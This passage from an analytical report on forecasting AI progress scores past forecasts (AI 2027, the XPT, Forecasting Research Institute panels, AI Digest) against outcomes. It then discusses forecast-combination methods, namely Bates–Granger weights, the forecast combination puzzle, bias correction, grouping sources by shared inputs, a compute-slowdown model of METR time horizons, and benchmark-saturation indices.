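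That figure depends on how the group averaged. Taking every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

The scenario's accuracy also varied widely by category. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. An analyst scoring this source has to decide which curve counts as the forecast.

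The forecast of how much AI would speed up software research also received a poor grade. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably unfair. A METR study published after the scenario had led the group to lower its estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. By the end of the year, the speed-up had only reached roughly the level the group had first assumed for the start of the year.

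*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's next self-assessment, reported in August 2026 that events were now moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, which had done badly. Dropping them could account for part of the improvement.

The group uses these grades to update its forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder one month earlier to account for the August grade, so an analyst who also adjusted Kokotajlo's forecast for the scenario's pace would make the same correction twice.

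Compute-based models have had a more informal check. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra's model was close on how much developers would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But it used a rate of 30% a year for algorithmic improvement, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. An error that large in one input can make a model's forecast date far too late, even if most of its other inputs are right.

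### Forecasts for 2026

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel to forecast the best score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert answered 14%. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The institute therefore concluded that the best 2026 score would be at least 33%.

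The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented on the article that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one AI model from three to five.

The panel's other early result concerns METR's time horizon at 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3.0 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median. If the time horizon doubled about every seven months, as the experts' forecast implied, it would pass their median within another month.

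In August 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked its author's own January forecasts of whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of the year. The author had given AI an 80% chance on each of five easier tasks and a 20% chance on each of five harder ones.

By 13 August AI had completed, or probably completed, three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It had not clearly completed any of the harder ones, though the author thought recent AI proofs met the spirit of one of them, a publishable mathematics paper. The stated probabilities imply that AI would complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by December, so the forecasts look reasonable to date. The author judged that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. However, two AI models did much of the grading, and the author had picked tasks partly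 because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, provides a longer record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the tally doesn't separate long shots, for which that rate would be impressive, from near-certainties, for which it would be poor. The grades also involve judgement. For example, the report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. It counted the prediction as a hit because Kimi K3 led a ranking for web development, while accepting that this wasn't overall supremacy.

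The table lists the main AI results. XPT percentages are the average probability each group gave to the outcomes, and most other forecasts are medians.

| Source | Question | Forecast origin | Lead time | Forecast and outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, via Steinhardt | MATH | August 2021 | 10 months | 12.7%; 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt | MATH | July 2022 | 11 months | 69.6%, at his 41st percentile | Slightly too high |
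| XPT experts | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | Mid-2022 | About 2 years | 30% on the outcomes | Too low |
| XPT superforecasters | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | Mid-2022 | About 2 years | 12% on the outcomes | Too low |
| XPT, both groups | Olympiad gold | Mid-2022 | 3 years | 8.6% and 2.3%; July 2025 | Too late |
| AI Digest, via Epoch AI | FrontierMath | Around end of 2024 | 1 year | 40%; 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest, via Epoch AI | Cybench | Around end of 2024 | 1 year | 62%; 82% | Too low |
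| AI Digest, via Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | Around end of 2024 | 1 year | 88%; 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest, via Epoch AI | Revenue of three companies | Around end of 2024 | 1 year | $16bn; $30.4bn | Too low |
| AI Futures Project | SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | A few months | 85%; 74.5% | Too high |
| AI Futures Project | OpenAI revenue | April 2025 | About 8 months | $18bn; about $20bn | Slightly too low |
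| Panel experts, via Forecasting Research Institute | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | November–December 2025 | About 1 year | 14%; at least 33% | Too low |
| Panel experts, via Forecasting Research Institute | 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | About 8 months | 3.4 hours; at least 3.1 by 8 May | Open, probably too low |
| Planned Obsolescence | Ten tasks | January 2026 | Under 1 year | Partly open in August | Too slow so far |

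### Questions that resolve early

Most forecasts in the table underestimated progress, but some of them are there because of when the scoring took place. A forecast of the year something will happen can be resolved before that year only if progress is fast, so the table leaves out questions that are still open because progress has been slow.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose two sources date 20 milestones. Source A always forecasts arrival in two years, and source B always forecasts eight. Half the milestones arrive in two years and half in eight. After three years, only the ten fast ones have resolved. On the log scale, A's average loss is 0 and B's is (log₂ 2 − log₂ 8)² = 4. After eight years, when all 20 have resolved, both averages are 2, so the sources are equally good. An analyst who set weights after three years would have given A all the weight.

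Let *T* be the arrival date, *c* the scoring date and *L* the loss. The analyst wants the expected loss E[*L*], but the resolved questions give E[*L* | *T* ≤ *c*], the expected loss when arrival happens by the scoring date. This favours forecasters who expected early dates.

The remedy is to score every milestone at the same checkpoint, including those that haven't arrived. The loss is −ln P(*T* ≤ *c*) if the milestone has arrived by date *c* and −ln P(*T* > *c*) if it hasn't, where P is the source's own probability. Suppose A gave each milestone a 90% chance of arriving within three years and B gave it 10%. On the ten that arrived, A's loss is 0.11 per milestone and B's is 2.30. On the ten that didn't, the losses swap. Both sources average 1.20 across all twenty, so the tie is visible after three years instead of eight.

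The XPT's Olympiad question was of this type, since it asked for the year of the first gold medal. Without it, the average probability is 30% for experts and 12% for superforecasters, so the experts' lead on AI doesn't depend on that question.

The panel's early results on levels have a similar bias. Its questions are about the best score reached by a deadline, which can only rise. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong within weeks, as the 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro was, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of the year. The analyst should record these questions as open until the deadline, even when the direction of the error is already obvious.

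The panel also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute later judged, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had probably drawn level.

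If AI soon outscores the human forecasters, all three groups will have predicted too late a date, adding to earlier underestimates of AI progress. Some respondents warned that this might happen for reasons other than better forecasting. The human scores date from 2024, many questions cover data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and so many AI systems are entering that one may eventually beat the human score by luck.

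Forecasts of very fast progress have an advantage in scoring because nobody can mark them wrong until their dates pass. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, leaves open his claim that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, because 18 months remained until the deadline. *AI 2027* is easier to score fairly because it includes predictions for fixed dates in 2025.

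### One period of fast growth

Early resolution doesn't explain most of the table, which includes many questions with fixed dates that have passed. The larger obstacle to conditional weights is that nearly all the resolved capability questions cover 2022 to 2026, a period of fast progress. Todd's comparison had the same limitation. The State of AI Report's predictions go back to 2018, but they mix technology with politics and media, and no rival forecaster answered the same questions.

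Even within the fast period, forecasts of more progress weren't always more accurate. The AI Futures Project expected more progress than anyone else in the table and overestimated it on most of its measures, while the AI Digest respondents, who were also optimistic, came close on several benchmarks.

The ranking of groups may not be stable. In the 2022 XPT, the experts expected more from AI than the superforecasters did. In 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, both on ForecastBench and on METR's time-horizon measure. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, against the experts' 2030. An analyst who favoured experts because of the XPT would be relying on a difference in outlook that has since reversed on at least some questions.

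The only condition these results might point to is a benchmark score's distance from its ceiling, which is known when a forecast is made. The AI Digest respondents and the AI Futures Project both forecast too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already about 72% when they started. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on the test had solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach the survey's forecast of 88%. But these are two forecasts about one benchmark in one year. The same respondents forecast too low on Cybench, which started at 35%, and the reasons may have nothing to do with ceilings, since some respondents expected laboratories to avoid publicizing high scores on a hacking test.

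No published study appears to have scored AI forecasts separately by regime or tested them for conditional predictive ability. Such tests are common in other fields. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies Giacomini and White's test to estimates of Singapore's current economic growth and firmly rejects the hypothesis that its chosen models and standard benchmarks are equally accurate. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) describes a version of the test that regresses the daily difference between two models' losses on information from the day before, such as earlier loss differences.

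The XPT produced four published comparisons between experts and superforecasters on AI in three years, whereas forecasts of electricity prices produce a new loss difference every day, or about 730 in two years. All four XPT comparisons favoured the experts and all came from a period of fast progress, so no regression could separate the effect of fast progress from an advantage the experts would have had anyway.

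## Fixed weights as the default

Four published comparisons between experts and superforecasters are too few to estimate even one fixed weight, let alone weights that change with conditions. An analyst therefore needs a default that requires little data and that any condition-dependent weights must beat. In economics, that default is usually the simple average of the forecasts.

### The best fixed weight for two sources

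In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger derived the weights that minimize the error variance when forecasts from two sources are combined. Wang and colleagues credit their paper with popularizing forecast combination. The derivation assumes that both sources are unbiased (their errors average zero) and that the size and correlation of their errors don't change.

Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the two sources' errors on a question, *s*₁ and *s*₂ the standard deviations of those errors, and *r* their correlation. If source 1 gets weight *w*₁ and source 2 gets the rest, the combined error is *w*₁*e*₁ + (1 − *w*₁)*e*₂. Its variance is

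*V* = *w*₁²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*₁)²*s*₂² + 2*w*₁(1 − *w*₁)*r s*₁*s*₂

Because the errors average zero, this variance is also the expected squared-error loss. Setting its derivative with respect to *w*₁ to zero gives the best weight:

*w*₁ = (*s*₂² − *r s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂)

Putting that weight back into the first formula gives the lowest variance the combination can reach:

*V*min = *s*₁²*s*₂²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂)

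As an invented example, suppose source 1's errors have a standard deviation of 1 doubling, source 2's have 1.2, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best weight on source 1 is 0.48/0.52 = 0.92, which gives a combined variance of 0.997. Equal weights give 1.09, and source 1 alone gives 1. Nearly all the gain over equal weights therefore comes from knowing which source is better, since adding source 2 to source 1 reduces the variance by only 0.003.

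The best weight on source 1 depends heavily on the correlation between the two sources' errors. With uncorrelated errors it would be 0.59. With a correlation of 0.9 it would be 1.29, leaving −0.29 for source 2. Source 2's weight is negative in that case because the sources share most of their errors and source 2's are larger. When source 2's forecast is higher, source 1's is probably too high as well, so the combination moves below both. But with only ten past outcomes, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the analyst couldn't tell which of these weights to use.

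### How estimation error uses up the gain

Using a weight other than the best one raises the variance by the square of the difference between the two weights, times *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂. That second factor is 0.52 in the example. Equal weights are off by 0.42, which adds 0.09 to the variance. An estimated weight that is typically off by 0.42 in either direction is no better than equal weights.

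The analyst can estimate the weight by regression on past errors. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, estimation adds *V*min/(*n* − 2) to the expected variance, where *n* is the number of past outcomes. The table applies this formula to the invented example.

| Past outcomes | Typical error in the estimated weight | Expected variance, estimated weight | Variance, equal weights |
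|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 13 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

With four outcomes, estimating the weight is worse than relying entirely on source 2, whose variance is 1.44. It takes about 13 outcomes for the estimated weight to match equal weights. If source 2's standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the possible gain would shrink to 0.025 and the break-even point would rise to about 42 outcomes. These counts assume that outcomes are independent, but the AI benchmark results are not independent.

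### The forecast combination puzzle

In 2004, the economists Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple averages beat weights designed to be optimal. In their own comparison, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best schemes often made little or no use of past performance. Wang and colleagues collect many similar results. In a study of economic growth and unemployment forecasts, few schemes beat the simple average. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series, an equal-weighted combination came third on the yearly series.

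The most common explanation is estimation error, as in the table. In 2009, Smith and Wallis argued this using the case of two unbiased sources whose best weight is exactly one half. Estimating the weight then only adds noise, so the simple average is more accurate. They found a small effect, but the gap it had to explain was also small.

A second explanation is that the best weights are often nearly equal. If all sources are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, equal weights are exactly optimal. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition, which is that each source's error variance plus its covariances with all the others must have the same total. Two sources meet this condition only if they are equally accurate, but with three or more, equal weights can be best even when one source is less accurate, because its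 errors covary less with the others'. Suppose three sources have error variances of 1, 1.2 and 1.4. If the covariance is 0.7 between the first and second, 0.5 between the first and third, and 0.3 between the second and third, each total is 2.2 and equal weights are best.

The gain can be negligible even if real errors don't meet the condition exactly. A 2026 paper by Elliott and Liao, summarized in *From Many Models, One* (2025), found that under realistic restrictions on the errors, the best weights may gain little over a simple average, even before accounting for estimation error.

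*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds the problem of instability, since weights fitted to one period may be wrong for the next. Suppose the two sources in the example swap accuracies after the analyst has put 0.92 on source 1. The variance becomes 1.37, while equal weights still give 1.09. Compared with equal weights, the unequal weights lower the variance by 0.09 if the ranking holds and raise it by 0.28 if it reverses, so the analyst should be at least 75% sure the ranking will hold before using them. That confidence is hard to justify in AI forecasting, where experts and superforecasters have already swapped outlooks on some questions.

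Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the puzzle arises partly because the tests miss real improvements. They simulated two models for which the best weight was 0.25 and tested whether estimated weights beat equal ones. At every sample size below 1,000, the test detected the improvement less than half the time. Economists who find no significant difference may therefore be overlooking a real gain. But an analyst with only a dozen outcomes would find it hard to exploit a gain that takes a thousand observations to detect.

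### When estimated weights win

In the same paper, Frazier and colleagues propose solving the puzzle by estimating the forecasting models and their weights together instead of fitting the models first. They find that this reliably beats equal weights except in trivial cases. It works only if the analyst controls the models. An analyst could do it with two trend extrapolations of their own, but not with an expert panel, which has no parameters to re-estimate.

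Estimated weights can also beat fixed weights when there are many related series to learn from. The second-best method in the M4 competition used 42 statistical features of each series to choose weights for nine models. It learned how to do this from the whole dataset of 100,000 series, far more than AI forecasting has.

Feng and colleagues found that the best weights depended on lead time. They combined forecasts of how much US shares would return above Treasury bills, using 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019. One month ahead, a blend of estimated and equal weights did best, and it was usually close to equal. At 12 and 24 months, estimated weights that corrected for bias and favoured recent data did best. The gains shrank when they extended the data to 2024. These results don't necessarily carry over to AI forecasts, even though many also look a year or two ahead, because the estimated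 weights drew on decades of monthly returns.

Restricting the weights is an easier way to limit the error that comes from estimating them. The usual restrictions are that the weights sum to one, which keeps a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased, and that none is negative. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) show in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that tighter restrictions generally reduce the variance of the combined forecast but increase its bias.

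In their simulations, looser weights usually forecast better, except when the predictors had heavy tails (frequent extreme values) and the models shared some of those predictors. In that case, non-negative weights that summed to one beat unrestricted weights. AI forecasts also share inputs, so the exception may be the more relevant result. But the simulations used 10,000 observations, which favors loose weights, and we can't tell from them what happens with ten observations.

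In the invented example with ten outcomes, restricting the estimated weight to between 0 and 1 lowers the expected variance from 1.12 to about 1.05, compared with 1.09 for equal weights. But if both sources had a standard deviation of 1, the expected variance would be about 0.95 with the restricted weight and 0.90 with equal weights. Choosing restricted weights over equal weights therefore assumes that the sources differ in accuracy. Some evidence from practice supports this choice. Wang and colleagues cite two 1992 studies in which non-negative weights were at least as accurate and robust as the simple average.

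Bates and Granger also suggested ignoring correlations and weighting each source by the inverse of its past squared error. In the example, this rule gives source 1 a weight of 0.59 and produces a variance of 1.05 if the analyst knows both error variances. It achieves over a third of the possible gain and can't produce a negative weight. In two large comparisons from 1974 and 1983, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that estimated them. The rule works less well when several sources are near copies of one another.

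### Sources that share inputs

Several of the AI forecasts use the same data. For example, the AI Futures Project relies partly on the same METR and Epoch AI series as the two trend extrapolations. If METR's tasks overstate progress on real work, every forecast based on them will tend to be too early. Treating these forecasts as independent counts METR's measurements several times.

Lee and Seregina (2021), in *Learning from Forecast Errors*, show that the professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank tend to overestimate or underestimate growth together. They split each forecaster's error into a shared part and an individual part, and use the split to estimate weights for combining the forecasts. In their tests on economic data, the resulting combinations beat equal weights. The method needs a long record of errors, and no published study appears to have measured the correlations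 between AI forecasters' errors.

An analyst without that record can group sources by their main input, average within each group, and then average across groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three forecasts rely on METR's series and a fourth doesn't, and that each has an error variance of 1. For each METR-based forecast, 0.8 of that variance comes from an error all three share and 0.2 from an independent error. The fourth forecast's error is unrelated to theirs.

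| Weighting | Weight on the METR group | Weight on the fourth source | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per source | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Equal weight per group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Best possible | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Grouping comes close to the best possible result without estimating anything. It also keeps additional forecasts that rely on the same data from raising the variance. If ten forecasts instead of three relied on METR's series, equal weights per source would raise the variance to 0.69, while equal weights per group would lower it slightly.

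Grouping by input can give a poor forecast half the weight merely because it is different. In the example, grouping is worse than equal weights per source once the fourth source's error variance exceeds about 1.44. A related method from economics groups forecasters by past accuracy instead, averages within each group, and then estimates weights for the groups. This deals with poor forecasters directly but needs past scores for everyone.

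A reasonable first grouping of the main AI sources would put the METR trend, the capability-index trend and the AI Futures Project in one group, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters in a second, and Metaculus in a third. Each group would get a third of the weight on any question that all three address. The groups are not independent, because the Institute's panelists and Metaculus users can read METR's results. The analyst should therefore try at least one other grouping, such as separating the two trends from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and report how much the combined forecast changes.

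### Mean, median or trimmed mean

Weighting forecasts equally usually means taking their arithmetic mean, which one extreme forecast can dominate. Suppose five sources date the same milestone to 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034 and 2060. The mean is 2036, later than four of the five. The median is 2031, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the earliest and latest dates and averages the rest. If the last source had answered "never", the mean would be undefined, but the median would still be 2031.

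The evidence is mixed on whether the mean or the median is more accurate. Of the studies Wang and colleagues review, one found no significant difference, Stock and Watson's favoured the mean, and others favoured the median. In a 2008 comparison, trimmed means looked appealing, particularly when forecasts differed widely, as AI timelines do. In the XPT, the median was much more accurate than individual forecasters, but this doesn't show whether a mean would have done as well.

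A median doesn't solve the problem of shared inputs. If three of five sources follow METR's trend and give neighbouring dates, the median will always be one of those three. The analyst should form the groups first and then take the median of the group forecasts. With only two groups the median is the same as the mean, and with three it is simply the middle group's forecast, so the choice matters more when there are many groups. (Combining whole probability distributions raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

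### Correcting bias

The Bates and Granger formula assumes unbiased sources, but most of the AI forecasts scored so far were too low. Averaging can't remove an error that all the sources share. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends checking each source for bias and subtracting its average error before setting weights.

Correcting bias before setting weights matters because a precise but biased source otherwise gets too little weight. Suppose source 1 is one doubling too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and source 2 is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. Source 1's mean squared error is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so weighting by inverse squared error gives it a weight of 0.44. Correcting its bias first reduces its squared error to 0.25 and raises its weight to 0.80.

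Regression can do both steps at once by including a constant *a* that absorbs the bias:

*y* = *a* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂

In the simulations by Zou and colleagues, this version removed the average error from the data used to fit it. It also requires estimating one more number. With equal weights, the analyst needs only the average error of the combined forecast, provided every source answered the same questions.

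Even a simple correction can increase the expected loss if it is estimated from too few outcomes. Correcting for a bias *b* estimated from *n* independent outcomes with standard deviation *s* removes *b*² from the expected loss but adds about *s*²/*n*, so it helps only if *n* is greater than *s*²/*b*². If the bias is half a doubling and the standard deviation is one doubling, the correction needs more than four outcomes to help.

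Those outcomes also have to come from the same kind of question as the forecast the analyst wants to correct. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast of AI companies' revenue was 0.93 doublings too low. Applying that correction to their FrontierMath forecast, which was almost exactly right, would have nearly doubled it.

A constant correction also assumes that the bias is constant. If forecasts were too low from 2022 to 2026 because progress was unusually fast, adding their average shortfall to the next forecast would make it too high in a slower period.

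## Choosing conditions that can be observed in advance

A bias correction fitted to a fast period fails in a slow one, so the analyst needs a sign of which kind of period is coming that is available when the forecast is made. Two conditions are plausibly linked to the accuracy of AI forecasts. One is growth in compute, the computing power developers use to build AI. The other is benchmark saturation, when the best scores are so close to a test's ceiling that it no longer measures progress. Neither has a proven record of showing which AI forecaster to trust.

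### What a usable condition needs

Economists and data scientists face the same choice in other fields. Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan (2026), in *FACTS-MAS*, describe a system that combines forecasts of housing and unemployment data. They require that a regime variable represent a meaningful state of whatever they are forecasting, and that they can compute it at the forecast origin without future information. AI forecasts have a much shorter record, so the analyst should ask for more:

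1. The analyst can measure the condition at the forecast origin from data published by then.
2. A stated mechanism links it to the loss difference between sources.
3. It took different values during the period for which scores exist.
4. It usually lasts long enough to cover most of the lead time.
5. The analyst fixes its definition and thresholds before looking at the losses.

The second requirement rules out any condition that raises every source's loss by the same amount. Such a condition may be very informative about AI progress, but it doesn't change the differences in loss between sources, so it gives no reason to change their weights.

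The regimes used by Karthikeyan and colleagues show why the third matters. They sorted dates by whether the US central bank's main interest rate had risen or fallen by more than 0.25 percentage points in 13 weeks. All 15 cities in their housing data shared the same rate, and the data contained only one substantial period of rising rates. When they shuffled the regime labels at random, 27% of the shuffles forecast at least as well as the real labels 13 weeks ahead, and 46% did eight weeks ahead. They found no evidence that the labels carried useful information.

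A regime with a 5% chance of ending each month has a 54% chance of lasting a year and a 29% chance of lasting two. Knowing that such a regime holds today might help forecast next year's benchmark scores, but it would help little with a milestone in 2032.

### The compute-slowdown model

The most explicit mechanism for compute growth comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts from the time horizon, *Y*, as some function *F* of effective compute:

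*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Here *C* is the compute used to train a model and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling *C*.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve, with *E* for the compute that developers spend on experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

A larger λ means extra experiments speed up research more, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. If algorithms improve too fast for the available compute, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. The growth rate of *A* therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it gets halfway there within months, so they ignore the adjustment period.

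The growth rate of the time horizon is the growth rate of *C* plus that of *A*, multiplied by γ, the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and

growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)*g*

Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon, so its doubling time would go from seven months to fourteen. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 from other research. Together, these values imply that 1% growth in compute goes with about 0.9% growth in the time horizon, which fits their observation that OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the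 same rate.

To check whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level and found that a single slope explained most of the remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute raised the R² to 0.949.

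The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also tests only the link between training compute and the time horizon. About half of the predicted slowdown comes from the other link, between experimental compute and better algorithms, which the comparison can't test because it holds algorithms fixed.

### What a slowdown would do to the dates

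For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In those forecasts, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% success on those tasks seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown begins.

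The delays grow if returns to compute diminish. A curve that allowed for this fitted the two families slightly better (R² of 0.972). It implies a seven-year delay in reaching 50% success on one-week tasks, compared with two years in the main version.

The spending forecast is now more than a year old. The model's web app accepts any compute path, so the analyst should enter the latest projection available when the forecast is made. The time-horizon trend also needs updating. At the pace METR found on its newest tasks, the time horizon would reach a work month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown, so the four-year delay would disappear.

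A work year of 2,000 hours would follow around July 2028. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, the model would move that date to about February 2029. (This is an illustration, since it assumes that the newest trend would otherwise continue unchanged.)

The faster trend is also hard to reconcile with the model. A doubling time of 3.6 months means progress is nearly twice as fast as before, so under the model, the growth rate of compute should have nearly doubled too. If it didn't, either the new tasks account for the difference or something other than compute is speeding up progress.

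### Could software speed up without more compute?

AI itself could be that other driver. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms at an accelerating pace without more hardware. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

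That check used the growth of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year, but AI systems that do research could increase the effective workforce much faster. Suppose compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, the same pace as a time horizon that doubles every seven months. With the paper's parameter values, effective research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to offset a halving of compute growth. If better algorithms also made the AI researchers more productive, each improvement could speed up the next.

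The best evidence for this objection is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. As Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether compute is one of them.

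There is also evidence that AI can't yet replace all research labour. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. An analyst should therefore treat the proportional link between compute and the time horizon as one hypothesis, which becomes less reliable as AI does more of the research.

### Which sources a compute slowdown would favour

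A slowdown would make sources that extend the recent trend less accurate and sources that already expect slower progress more accurate. Suppose a trend extrapolation assumes a doubling time of four months and an expert panel assumes seven months. The table shows the losses of their two-year forecasts on the log scale, using invented outcomes.

| Compute growth | Doublings in two years | Loss, trend forecast (6 doublings) | Loss, panel forecast (3.4 doublings) |
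|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 6 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Halves | 3 | 9 | 0.2 |

A compute-based model could do well in both cases, but only if it projected compute correctly. If it still used the old growth rate, it would err in the same direction as the trend extrapolation.

Compute growth has a clear mechanism and may also give some warning. Developers need time to turn new compute into released models, so a slowdown in the past year could show up in next year's time horizons. But the derivation relies on compute having grown at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and without a slowdown in that period, we can't tell which sources forecast better during one.

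### Forecasting a score that has a ceiling

Benchmark saturation has a more mechanical effect on forecasts. A score can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow even if AI keeps improving. A simple description of this is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *s* is the score as a share of the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. A straight-line forecast extends the current slope, which is *rs*(1 − *s*). At a score of 90% with *r* = 1, the slope is 9 points per period, so the forecast for two periods ahead is 108% of the ceiling.

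| Score at the origin | Straight-line forecast | Outcome on the curve | Error of the line | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 65% | −13 points | −45 points |
| 50% | 100% | 88% | +12 points | −38 points |
| 90% | 108% | 98.5% | +9.5 points | −8.5 points |

The line's forecast is too low when the starting score is 20% and too high when it is 50%. In both cases it is more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it is less accurate when the starting score is 90%. Which of the two forecasts is better therefore depends on the starting score, which the analyst can observe when making the forecast.

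Better extrapolation would remove most of this effect. Capping the line at 100% reduces its error from 90% to 1.5 points. Drawing the line through the log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), removes the error, because the logistic curve is straight on that scale. Saturation is useful as a condition only if some sources handle ceilings worse than others.

Human forecasters know that benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, but they may not know the highest score attainable in practice. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the example of SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that some tests reject correct solutions. If flaws like these limited the attainable score to 90%, a model that scored 81% would already have reached nine tenths of the maximum.

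### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They call it stagnation when the top scores are close together but well below that maximum, a situation that a better kind of model could end.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap. If *R* is the gap divided by its standard error, the index is

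*S* = e^(−*R*²)

An index value near 1 means the top models are almost indistinguishable. On a 400-question test with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 86%, the index is 0.86. If the two scores were 12% and 8%, it would be 0.84, even though the models would have plenty of room to improve. An analyst therefore can't tell from the index alone whether scores are near the benchmark's ceiling.

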